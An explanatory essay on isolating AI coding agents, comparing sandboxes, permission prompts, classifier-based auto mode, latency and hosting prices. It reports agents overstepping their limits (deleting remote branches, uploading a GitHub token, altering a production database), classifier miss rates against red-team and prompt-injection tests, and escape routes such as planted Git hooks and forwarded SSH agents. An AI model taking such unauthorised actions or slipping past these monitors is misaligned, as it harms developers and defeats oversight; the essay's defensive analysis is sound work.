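A local microVM answers most of this objection but is harder to run. VirtusLab estimates that virtual machines "add an order of magnitude more operational and conceptual overhead". It also argues that developers have to trust the sandbox, which is easier when the sandbox is simple and uses widely audited parts.

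How much a shared kernel matters depends on the threat. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake does not attack the kernel, so process rules are enough to protect files outside the project. They are less reassuring against malicious code written to escape. A missing network rule may be a more immediate weakness than a shared kernel. Of the 18 actual sandboxes in VirtusLab's comparison, seven can't limit an agent with internet access to chosen sites, including two that are full virtual machines.

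A kernel boundary doesn't protect the project folder if the agent can write to it. The agent can delete uncommitted work that Git can't restore. It can also plant a Git hook that runs on the host at the developer's next commit. Docker warns that these hooks don't appear in the output of `git diff`, so a developer who reviews only the diff will miss them.

Codex's process rules are stricter than Docker's default on this point. They make the project's `.git` folder read-only, so sandboxed commands can't plant a hook there or make an ordinary commit, which writes to the same folder. Docker's clone mode also protects the original repository, but the developer no longer sees the agent's edits immediately. For ordinary folders, Cowork has a setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

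Docker's default settings leave some less obvious openings. If a file in the mounted project is a hard link, a second name for a file stored elsewhere, the coding agent can change the original through it. Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default, a program that proves the developer's identity to other servers. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the microVM can use them through that program. A manipulated coding agent might therefore log in to a server with a key it can't read, if the network rules allow the connection.

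The laptop's limited resources are the other constraint. Docker concedes that a microVM with its own Docker engine uses more resources than a container. Separate sandboxes do not share Docker images, so a developer who runs several agents may store the same components several times. Each virtual machine also competes for memory with the editor, the browser and the application under test.

Docker's *Cloud sandboxes* recommends the remote version for developers who don't want to depend on their computer's processing power or virtualization support, and for large builds that would drain a laptop's battery. Process rules avoid most of these demands on the machine because they don't start a second operating system.

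Local sandboxes can also handle some projects that a Linux microVM can't. Prasakis notes that SideKernel can't test native Mac applications built with SwiftUI, Apple's interface toolkit. Developers of those applications need a sandbox that runs commands directly on macOS, such as one based on Seatbelt.

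## The case for working without a sandbox

A coding agent is most useful when it can use the project's real databases and logins and the tools already on the developer's machine. A sandbox blocks some of these, so the developer has to restore access to them one at a time. To run a login test, for example, the developer might expose the password file, open a route to the database on the laptop and let Docker run outside the sandbox. If the test also calls an internal company server, it needs a network rule too.

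Anthropic builds sandboxes, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because the developer has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Each exception also reduces the protection. Once the agent can read the password file and reach the database, the sandbox no longer protects either, although it still protects the rest of the laptop.

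Most of an agent's mistakes are also easy to undo, at least if they stay in the code. Git keeps earlier versions of a project, so a developer who dislikes the agent's edits can return to the last commit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The sample was not representative, and the answers don't show how often each problem occurs, but they suggest developers spend more effort correcting bad code than preventing disasters.

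Git can't undo damage outside the repository. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents took actions they shouldn't have. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository, which a team can usually restore from someone's copy. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Without a sandbox, the developer or another model has to stop actions like these before they happen.

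### Asking the developer each time

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the developer for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Fixing the login test might produce one prompt to run the test, another to edit the code and a third to run the test again. Anthropic launched Claude Code this way because its typical user can read a shell command and judge the risk.

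A person can also weigh things that are hard to write into a sandbox's rules. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Deleting a database may be routine on a test machine but disastrous in production, and the developer usually knows which of the two the agent is working on.

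But people stop reading the approval prompts. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of the launch, and its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate alone does not show inattention, because most requests may be harmless. If 95 of every 100 requests are safe, a developer who studies each one will approve 95% and a developer who never looks will approve 100%, but only the first provides any protection. Salerno and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, in which a tool treats repeated approvals as a stable preference when the developer may just have been tired.

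Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, which shows that they don't approve everything. However, a developer can reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the comparison is little evidence of how well they spot danger.

Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This could be a better use of attention than answering every prompt, but it only works while someone is watching, and it gets harder with several agents running at once.

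Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence of inattention. In their survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers controlled for how much each person used agents.

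Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of attention to permission prompts among 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

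The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too pessimistic. Anthropic was also preparing to replace manual approval as the default when it commissioned the study.

People did better in an experiment with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Based on Yan's figures, people who approved each action blocked a share of those seven about six percentage points higher than an automated reviewer did, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants had little time to tire over 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions overstepped the user's request, whereas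 a coding agent can ask for hundreds of approvals and rarely attempt anything dangerous.

### Letting a classifier answer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow an action. Reading files and editing ordinary files in the project folder normally skip the classifier, partly because the developer can review and undo edits with Git. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

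The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking. If the decision is to block, it reasons more carefully about the same information. It receives the developer's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval.

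In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a task with 250 similar actions would have about one needless block. In another Anthropic test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what the user had authorised, the classifier let 17% through.

The quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions.

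The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, or about nine. Even with a random sample of that size, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic did not sample randomly but collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It is good enough to show that the classifier misses a meaningful share of dangerous actions, but not how often a typical session ends in harm, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous.

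Anthropic has since published results from other tests, which are easier to compare side by side.

| Test | Number of cases | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% |
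| Trajectory Labs' planted instructions | 720 | 0% |

These rates don't form a trend, because each test used different cases. The zero is also weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks, because most of the protection came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator hired by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. Even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode later in August, although his samples were small.

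Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions are closer to everyday work than a staged test is. But users may choose auto mode for different kinds of tasks, and Anthropic used a model to grade the harm.

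There is less independent evidence. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they call the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Yan, summarising research on such requests, writes that automated permission systems missed some cases they should have caught.

Anthropic nevertheless moved quickly to make auto mode the default. It released a preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made the mode generally available in July. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In recent versions, it is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations using Anthropic's HIPAA configuration. Developers and administrators can choose another mode.

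A developer who installs Claude Code and changes nothing therefore usually works with a classifier and no sandbox. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It considers auto mode a large improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The planted-command study suggests that few people check that carefully for long.

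### Arguments for taking the prompts away

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) argued both that developers should always use bypass mode and that they should never use it. In its favour, he said it makes Claude Code feel like a different product. With permission prompts on, the developer has to watch constantly and approve something every few steps. In bypass mode, Willison could give Claude a hard problem and do something else. Once, while he had breakfast, Claude got a text-recognition model running on unfamiliar hardware in 40 minutes, with three further prompts from him.

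However, that project ran in a fresh Docker container on a separate machine, and Willison started his other two examples in Claude Code on the web. All three examples show the value of working without permission prompts, but he was mostly working within the kinds of isolation that developers give up when they work without a sandbox.

Willison opposes bypass mode because of planted instructions, an attack he named prompt injection. He argues that developers should assume anyone who can get text in front of the model controls what the agent does next. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted text and can send messages out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent with a developer's real logins and an open network connection meets all three conditions.

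Willison rejected AI-based detection as a solution because it doesn't work every time. He recommended a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer, with tight control over the network.

Willison (2026) softened one part of this view after Anthropic published its August results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

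*--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, by Fisher, a founding engineer at Granola, goes further in rejecting approval prompts. Fisher describes approving a script, then each new version of it, until approval becomes a reflex. The developer is then effectively in bypass mode but still has to sit at the keyboard. Worse, the prompts encourage people to leave powerful credentials on the machine because they expect to catch any misuse.

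Fisher's alternative is to control what the agent's credentials allow, as companies already do for employees. Instead of reading every script an employee runs, a company gives the employee an account, and the database or other service checks each request against that account's permissions. For the login test, the developer could give the agent an account that reaches only a test database. The agent could then run any script without being able to alter customer records.

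This is a good argument against relying on prompts, but it doesn't establish that bypass mode is safer. Fisher assumes that turning off the prompts will force developers to restrict their credentials, but some will turn them off without restricting anything. Limited accounts also don't protect private files on the laptop, which the agent can still read or delete. Fisher's approach moves the boundary from the developer's machine to the services the agent uses, so the agent loses some of the real access that made working without a sandbox attractive.

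### The reply from containment

Supporters of containment can accept that people tire and that classifiers do better, but still object that neither sets a firm limit. Anthropic makes this objection to its own product, saying that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss. If an agent attempted four dangerous actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one got through. If the developer's cloud credentials are kept out of the sandbox, the agent can't steal them from it, however persuasive the instruction.

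Developers can use Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode together. The sandbox alone had already reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic presents auto mode as the protection to rely on more heavily where an isolation boundary isn't available.

The argument from version control is weakest when data leaves the machine. Git can restore a deleted file, but it can't retrieve a password or a customer's records from someone who has copied them. The developer can replace the password if they know about the theft. Anthropic warns that they may not know, because when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

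## How much time isolation adds

An agent in bypass mode with no sandbox is the natural baseline for judging how much isolation slows the work. The extra delay can come from four places. A new environment has to start, tool calls may have to cross a network, commands may use files on the far side of a boundary, and code may have to travel between machines. A rough formula adds the four together:

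> added time = start-up + tool calls × (round trip + sandbox overhead) + file operations × serial round trips per operation × round trip + copying

The round trip is the time it takes to send a message to the other machine and get an answer back. Round trips are serial when each must finish before the next can begin. The formula counts only extra time, so a test suite that takes a minute on any machine adds nothing.

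### A search that takes 13 minutes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the developer keeps the harness on a laptop and runs the commands on a remote machine, with a round trip of 80 milliseconds. Fixing the login test takes 200 tool calls, and each call needs one round trip. The round trips add 16 seconds to the session.

Suppose the agent searches the project for every use of the login function. The project's 5,000 files are still on the laptop, and the remote machine mounts the folder over the network. The search program has to open each file and then read it, which takes two serial round trips. The search therefore needs 10,000 round trips, which add 800 seconds, fifty times the delay from the round trips for all 200 tool calls.

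If the files are on the remote machine too, the harness sends one search command and receives one list of matches, so the network adds 0.08 seconds. A program should therefore run on the machine that holds the files it reads. The harness can be far away without adding much delay, because only commands and results pass between it and that machine.

Two hundred tool calls is a long session. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls, nine in ten had 176 or fewer, and about one in a hundred had more than 1,400. At 80 milliseconds per call, isolation would add two seconds to the median session and nearly two minutes or more to the longest one in a hundred.

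The 800-second search is close to a worst case. A network file system can keep copies of recently used files, and some search programs request many files at once. With 50 requests under way at a time, the search would take about 16 seconds. Even with one request at a time, it would take only five seconds between two servers in the same data centre, where a round trip takes half a millisecond. Mounting a laptop's folder on a distant machine is therefore the setup to avoid.

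### Why small files are slow

The search is slow because of the number of files, not their size. If each of the 5,000 files is two kilobytes, the project totals 10 megabytes, and a 100-megabit connection can transfer that as a single archive in about a second.

Ordinary development tools handle files this way. By default, `git status` checks the size and modification time of every file Git tracks, even if the developer has changed only one line. A JavaScript project may keep tens of thousands of small files in its dependency folder, and a test runner may open thousands of them before it runs the first test.

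File watchers normally rely on the kernel to notify them of changes, but the kernel on one side of a mount may not detect a change made on the other side. Prasakis found this fault in all five local microVMs he tested. Without notifications, a watcher has to check every file repeatedly. At one 80-millisecond round trip per file, a single pass over 5,000 files would take almost seven minutes.

A shared folder in a local virtual machine has the same problem, but the delays are much shorter. When a program inside the machine opens a shared file, its request goes to the host and back. VirtioFS, a common way of sharing folders, doesn't use a network but still makes this round trip whenever the virtual machine hasn't cached the answer. If each round trip took a tenth of a millisecond, the 5,000-file search would take one extra second. Installing 50,000 small files with four round trips each would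 take an extra 20 seconds. The developer can avoid much of this delay by keeping the dependency folder on the virtual machine's own disk and sharing only the source code.

Measurements from *Sandlock* show that a crossing can take very little time when both sides are on the same machine. Sandlock sends some network requests through a supervisor, a separate program that checks them. This raised the median round trip for a short message between two local programs from 20 to 55 microseconds. At an extra 35 microseconds each, 10,000 crossings would add about a third of a second. File requests may take more or less time than this, but even if the estimate is off by a considerable amount, a local crossing would still be much faster than an 80-millisecond one.

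gVisor adds a different kind of file delay because its own kernel handles the program's requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of AI agents in healthcare, puts the slowdown at roughly 20 to 40% for sequential reads, in which a program reads a file from beginning to end. gVisor also added two to five milliseconds to each new network connection. The paper considers both acceptable because the agents mostly wait for a model, which takes between half a second and three seconds to respond.

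That argument is weaker for a coding agent. An agent compiling a large project can't continue until the compiler has read its files, so slower reads delay the whole task. Sequential reading also differs from running `git status`, which briefly checks many files. The 20 to 40% range is therefore a reasonable warning for builds but a poor estimate for small files.

### The overhead of each command

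The sandbox itself can add time to every command, even on a laptop. Sandlock's developers found that it added about five milliseconds to the start-up time of a trivial command. The same command took roughly a quarter of a second in a new Docker container, about 44 times as long as under Sandlock. Their rougher estimates of start-up time are 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights.

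Over 200 commands, a delay of five milliseconds per command adds up to one second, and a delay of 30 milliseconds adds up to six. Starting a new Docker container for every command would add about a minute. Sandlock's developers have a stake in these comparisons and ran their tests on a single workstation, but even as rough estimates, the figures show that process rules add little delay.

Containers and microVMs look worse in this comparison than they usually are in practice, because products such as Docker Sandboxes start the environment once and reuse it for many commands. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, a study of training coding agents, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that each step spent 0.22 to 0.23 seconds on communication and execution when the container was already running. The figure was 0.21 to 0.25 seconds with their lighter sandbox, which uses Linux's own isolation features without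 a container.

The container runs hit a 60-second timeout almost once per task on average, compared with about once in every three tasks for the lighter sandbox. The researchers ran their containers on a separate server, so the comparison doesn't show whether the containers, the server or the connection caused the difference. One 60-second timeout takes as long as 750 round trips of 80 milliseconds, so an unreliable connection can add more delay than a distant one.

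Coding agents also have overhead without a remote machine. Zhu and colleagues compared the time between a Codex tool call and its result with the time Codex reported for running the tool. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, longer than an 80-millisecond round trip. In about one call in a hundred, the gap was ten seconds or more. The researchers suspect that approvals account for many of the longest gaps. If so, working without a sandbox but with permission prompts can be slower than working in a remote sandbox.

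Chase calls network latency the main drawback of keeping the harness outside a remote sandbox, especially for work with many small executions. A sandbox that preserves files, variables and installed packages between calls needs fewer round trips, because the agent doesn't have to set them up again. Combining several commands in one call also reduces round trips. Agents could probably do this more often, since those studied by Zhu and colleagues averaged only 1.2 tool calls per model response.

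Frequent saving can add much more time than the network does. Some agents try several solutions and return to an earlier state when one fails, so they need to save the sandbox repeatedly. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 1.07 seconds per save on a self-hosted version of E2B and 0.84 seconds on CubeSandbox, another sandbox system. The agent has to wait during each save, so saving after each of 200 calls would add about three and a half minutes on E2B. To reduce this delay, *DeltaBox* proposes a way to save and restore sandboxes in milliseconds. An agent that saves only once, at the end of an ordinary bug fix, has little need for it.

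### How long a new environment takes to start

A cold start can take less than a second or several minutes, depending mostly on what the machine already has stored. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three Python packages for data analysis and machine learning. The host had no copy of the container's image, the set of files it starts from, so it had to download one over a fast one-gigabit connection. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the image layer that held the three packages took 15.0 of those seconds, while starting the container and loading the packages took 2.1.

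Keeping the image on the host removes the download, but packages still have to load. With a large image already in place, each of the three packages took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds to load from its source code, or between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds if Python had compiled it beforehand. Restoring a snapshot of the computer's memory, taken after the package had loaded, took only 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. The disk snapshots in Claude Code on the web save the developer the time spent downloading and installing packages, but not the time spent loading them.

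A memory snapshot takes longer to restore as it grows. In the researchers' measurements, restoring took about a third of a second plus three milliseconds for each megabyte. Putting every package anyone might need into one snapshot would therefore slow down every start. Leaving packages out is also risky, because the agent may need them later. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent's later steps loaded packages that its first step had not used.

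Readie keeps several small snapshots with different packages. For each script, it estimates how long each snapshot would take to restore and how long the missing packages would take to load, then chooses the fastest combination. In tests, this made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods using the same amount of storage. The tests used data-science scripts that could need almost any package. A coding agent working on one repository should gain less, because the repository normally lists its dependencies and a single snapshot can include them.

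Local containers can also start slowly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks, each in a fresh container on one powerful desktop computer. Start-up took 31 to 48% of the total time, not counting image downloads. Tasks took an average of 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other, so the wait for start-up was minutes long.

Podman, the container program, spent most of the start-up time changing the recorded ownership of the files in each image so that it could run without administrator rights. The images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes, and larger ones took longer. The delay is partly due to the chosen set-up, because the researchers waited again for every task, whereas a developer who keeps one container for a project would wait once.

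Yuan and colleagues reduced start-up time by avoiding large container images. Their sandboxes share common Python files, and each gets its own copy of the repository and the packages it needs. Copying these files one by one was slow, so the researchers packed them into compressed archives and limited how many could unpack at once. Preparation took 23 to 24 seconds, compared with about 90 for Docker containers. The tests involved 128 environments at a time, so a single developer would probably see shorter waits with either method.

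### Getting the start-up wait out of the way

An agent doesn't always need a sandbox when a session begins. Anthropic moved the harness of Managed Agents out of the container, so the model can start without waiting for the container to boot and clone the repository. The harness now requests a container only when a tool call needs one.

Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the wait before the model's first output, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by more than 90% at the 95th percentile, so the slowest starts improved most. Anthropic gives no absolute times, so the median improvement could be a second or a minute.

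A shorter time to first token lets the developer see a response sooner, but the fix may not arrive much sooner. An agent fixing the login test still needs a container, and if the harness requests it at the first command, the agent waits then instead of at the start. To shorten the whole task, the harness has to start the container while the model is doing something else.

*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that use many separate tools, each in its own sandbox. Most of the 32 sandboxes in the tests took two to four seconds to start, but the slowest took about 20. The system starts a tool's sandbox as soon as either of two programs finds a match. The first scans the model's output as it appears for words associated with each tool, and needs only two to match. The second compares the wider context with descriptions of the tools, which is slower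 but can recognise a request in unfamiliar words.

SpecBox also predicts the next tool from the order in which agents have used tools before. After a search for research papers, for example, an agent often opens one of them, so SpecBox can start the document reader's sandbox while the search is still running. It prepares at most one sandbox ahead, and only if it estimates at least a 60% chance that the agent will use that tool next. Starting a sandbox doesn't run the tool, and SpecBox discards any sandbox the agent doesn't need.

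Acting on either match kept the average wait to 124 milliseconds, although 5% of requests still had a cold start. Waiting for both programs to agree eliminated cold starts in that test but raised the average wait to 394 milliseconds, because the second program often returned its result late. In another test, predicting the next tool reduced the wait at the tenth step of a session from 583 to 97 milliseconds.

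SpecBox saved the most time under heavy load. At 20 requests a second, 99% of SpecBox sessions finished within 88.7 seconds, compared with 257.2 seconds when each sandbox started on demand. SpecBox also reuses some earlier results, so not all of that improvement comes from starting sandboxes early. At low load, sandbox start-up averaged less than four seconds in total per session, with or without SpecBox.

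Keeping every sandbox running would also remove cold starts, but it uses more memory. Zhang and colleagues claim that SpecBox's peak memory use is 45.9% lower, but the peaks they report, 49.4 and 80.6 gibibytes, imply a saving of about 39%.

The test tools included web browsers, notebooks and databases, but not a code repository. An agent fixing a login test usually stays in one environment, so there is only one main start-up delay to avoid. It also gains little from reusing results, since it must rerun the test after every edit. For coding, a service could get much of the benefit by starting the environment when the developer opens a session.

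### Copying code and results

The changes from a bug fix are usually a few kilobytes of text, which Git can transfer quickly. Images, dependencies and build output are much larger. The images in Zheng and colleagues' tests averaged 3.5 gigabytes. At full speed, transferring an image of that size would take 28 seconds over a one-gigabit connection and almost five minutes over a 100-megabit one. Home connections often upload more slowly than they download, so sending a large project from a laptop can take even longer.

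Copying within one machine is far quicker. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds to pass one gigabyte of results from a tool to the agent in ordinary messages. Shared memory cut this to six milliseconds, but it works only if the tool and the agent run on the same host. For one megabyte, which is already a long test log, the two methods differed by a third of a millisecond.

The number of file transfers can matter more than the speed of the connection. A remote agent that clones the repository once and pushes one branch makes two transfers. A developer who wants to see every edit in a local editor has to synchronise the files after each change, and may have to send corrections back before the agent continues.

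### Beside the model's own time

These delays would hardly matter if the model accounted for nearly all the time in a session, as one experiment suggests. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that running commands took only 1.9 to 3.5% of the total time when models worked in a sandbox with a terminal and files. A sandbox that doubled the time each command took would have made these tasks only 2 to 4% longer.

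But the tasks were math and science problems, questions about long documents, and writing exercises with strict rules. A typical command might do a calculation or search a text file. Coding agents also build programs and run tests, so several studies of coding report much higher shares.

*TomasuLLM* (2026) measured three sets of coding tasks, some with hundreds or thousands of tool actions. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) averaged results across three coding benchmarks, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) compared several harnesses and sets of tasks. The table lists their results alongside those of Cheng, Zheng and Zhu and their colleagues.

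| Work | Source | Share of time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics, documents and writing | Cheng and colleagues | 1.9–3.5% |
| Bug fixes in Python projects (SWE-bench Verified) | *TomasuLLM* | 35% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | *TomasuLLM* | 40% |
| Very long software tasks (SWE-Marathon) | *TomasuLLM* | 24% on average |
| Three coding benchmarks | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% on average |
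| Several sets of tasks and harnesses | *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* | 13–48% |
| Software tasks in fresh local containers | Zheng and colleagues | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |
| Everyday work of 43 developers | Zhu and colleagues | 59.8% |

In coding benchmarks, tools more typically take between a fifth and two fifths of the time, so 2% is much too low. The share varies widely between tasks, and in one of the long tasks, writing a decoder for compressed files, it was only 3.6%. Tests took 73% of the command time in Zheng and colleagues' runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with the other model. Installing packages took about another 10%, some of which a prepared environment could avoid.

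Isolation adds only some of the time a session spends on tools, because most commands would take time without it too. The share of the session spent on tools limits how much a sandbox can lengthen the session by slowing commands down. If tools take 35% of a session and the sandbox makes every command take 20% longer, the session becomes 7% longer. With a 40% slowdown, the top of the range for file reads under gVisor, it would become 14% longer. The increase would probably be smaller for real builds, because they also spend time computing.

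The figure for everyday work is harder to interpret because Zhu and colleagues counted questions to the user and work by sub-agents (further agents that the main agent starts) as tool calls, and both can take minutes without running a command. Calls of more than a minute also took 85% of the tool time, though they were only 4% of all calls. In the median request, tools took 0.3 seconds and the model took 28.8 seconds.

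An 80-millisecond round trip is trivial for a build that takes several minutes, but slow file access can slow the whole build. For a request with two quick commands, a cold start is the only delay the developer is likely to notice. I would therefore worry first about start-up time for short tasks and file access for long ones, and much less about the round trip for each call.

With a faster model, the same sandbox delay would be a larger share of the wait, which gives hosting companies a reason to run tools while the model is still working. *TomasuLLM* runs predicted commands before the model requests them, and it finished the three sets of tasks about 1.3 times as fast as an agent that waited for each step. Hiding all of the tool time would have made the Python bug fixes at most about 1.5 times as fast, because the model's work took the other 65% of the time.

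### The developer's wait

The agent often waits for the developer. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, the gaps before the user's next message made up 92% of the elapsed time. Some developers had left sessions open for days, but the share was still 64% when the researchers capped each gap at an hour. A developer who gives an agent a task and goes to lunch is unlikely to care about 16 seconds of network delay.

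The same round trip is more noticeable while typing. In a text editor that runs in a terminal on the remote machine, a letter normally appears only after the keystroke has reached that machine and the screen update has come back. With an 80-millisecond round trip, every letter appears slightly late, and an unstable connection makes the delay uneven. An editor that keeps the open file on the laptop and sends changes in the background can show each letter at once, but searches and code suggestions may still have to come from the remote machine.

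The total start-up delay also depends on how often a developer starts a new environment. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' data took 38 seconds, so a 17-second cold start would lengthen it by almost half. A developer who starts a new environment for every small question would face that delay each time, but using the same environment all afternoon would limit it to the first request.

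## What an isolated session costs

A remote sandbox is a rented computer, so the customer pays for processor time, memory, disk space and outgoing network traffic. Saved snapshots keep costing money after the session ends, and a sandbox left running by mistake may cost almost as much as a busy one. Someone also has to build and maintain the agent's environment, and the hosting bill doesn't include that work.

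Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, are a separate expense. The developer pays for them wherever the commands run, so using a sandbox mostly doesn't change this expense.

### Paying for time or for work

One of the three main ways hosting companies charge is a single fee per session-hour. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) sets this fee at $0.08 for Managed Agents, plus the cost of tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, billing pauses while Claude waits for the developer's next message or for approval of a tool call, but continues while the model works out its next step.

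E2B charges for sandboxes by the second. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* explains that customers pay for the virtual processors (vCPUs) and memory allocated to a sandbox, however little the agent uses them. The default sandbox, with two vCPUs and half a gigabyte of memory, costs about $0.109 an hour. A paused sandbox costs nothing. Depot, which also rents machines for building and testing software, charges by the second for each vCPU too, but lists no separate price for memory.

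Vercel and Cloudflare charge for active processor time. Vercel doesn't count time a program spends waiting for a network, a database or a model. In an example from Cloudflare (2025), a one-vCPU sandbox runs for an hour and uses a fifth of its processor on average. The processor charge for that hour fell from 7.2 cents to 1.44 cents when Cloudflare adopted this method in November 2025. Both companies still charge for all the memory a sandbox reserves, even when it is idle.

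The billing method matters because an agent's computer has little to do while the model works, and even downloading a package barely uses the processor. In its price examples, Vercel assumes the processor is busy 10% of the time.

Running a sandbox with two vCPUs and 4 GB of memory for an hour costs 16.6 cents at E2B's rates, regardless of what the agent does. Vercel charges for the processor only while it is active, so the same hour costs 11 cents at 10% processor use, including 8.5 cents for memory, and 34 cents at full use. The two companies charge the same at about 32% use, so Vercel is cheaper for an agent that mostly reads and edits, while E2B is cheaper for one that compiles all afternoon.

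Waiting for the developer can cost more than waiting for the model. If waiting for the developer takes up 92% of the session, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, an hour of work by the agent is spread over 12.5 hours. Anthropic would charge 8 cents for that work. The E2B sandbox would cost about $2.07 if nobody paused the machine during the gaps. If the share is 64%, as in the same data with long gaps capped, the E2B price would fall to 46 cents.

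Vercel limits this kind of waste by stopping a sandbox after five minutes unless the customer sets a longer limit. On paid plans a session can run for up to 24 hours at a stretch, but the customer pays for the reserved memory throughout.

The table gives list prices in US dollars, excluding tokens, storage and volume discounts. The last column gives the price of one hour on a machine with two vCPUs and 4 GB of memory, busy 10% of the time, where the provider's pricing method allows that calculation.

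| Service | Date of the price | What the customer pays for | List price | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | October 2026 | Time the session is running | $0.08 per session-hour | $0.08, whatever the load |
| E2B | Undated | Reserved processors and memory | $0.0504 per vCPU-hour, $0.0162 per GiB-hour | $0.17 |
| Vercel Sandbox | September 2026 | Active processor time, reserved memory | $0.128 per vCPU-hour, $0.0212 per GB-hour | $0.11 |
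| Cloudflare Sandboxes | November 2025 | Active processor time, reserved memory and disk | $0.072 per vCPU-hour | $0.014, plus memory and disk |
| Depot Sandboxes | November 2026 | Reserved processors | $0.18 per vCPU-hour | $0.36 |

These machines differ in memory. Cloudflare sells fixed sizes, and a customer who wants two vCPUs has to reserve 8 GiB of memory, according to its list of instance types. The smallest machine for Depot's managed agents also comes with 8 GB, so Depot's price includes more memory than E2B's.

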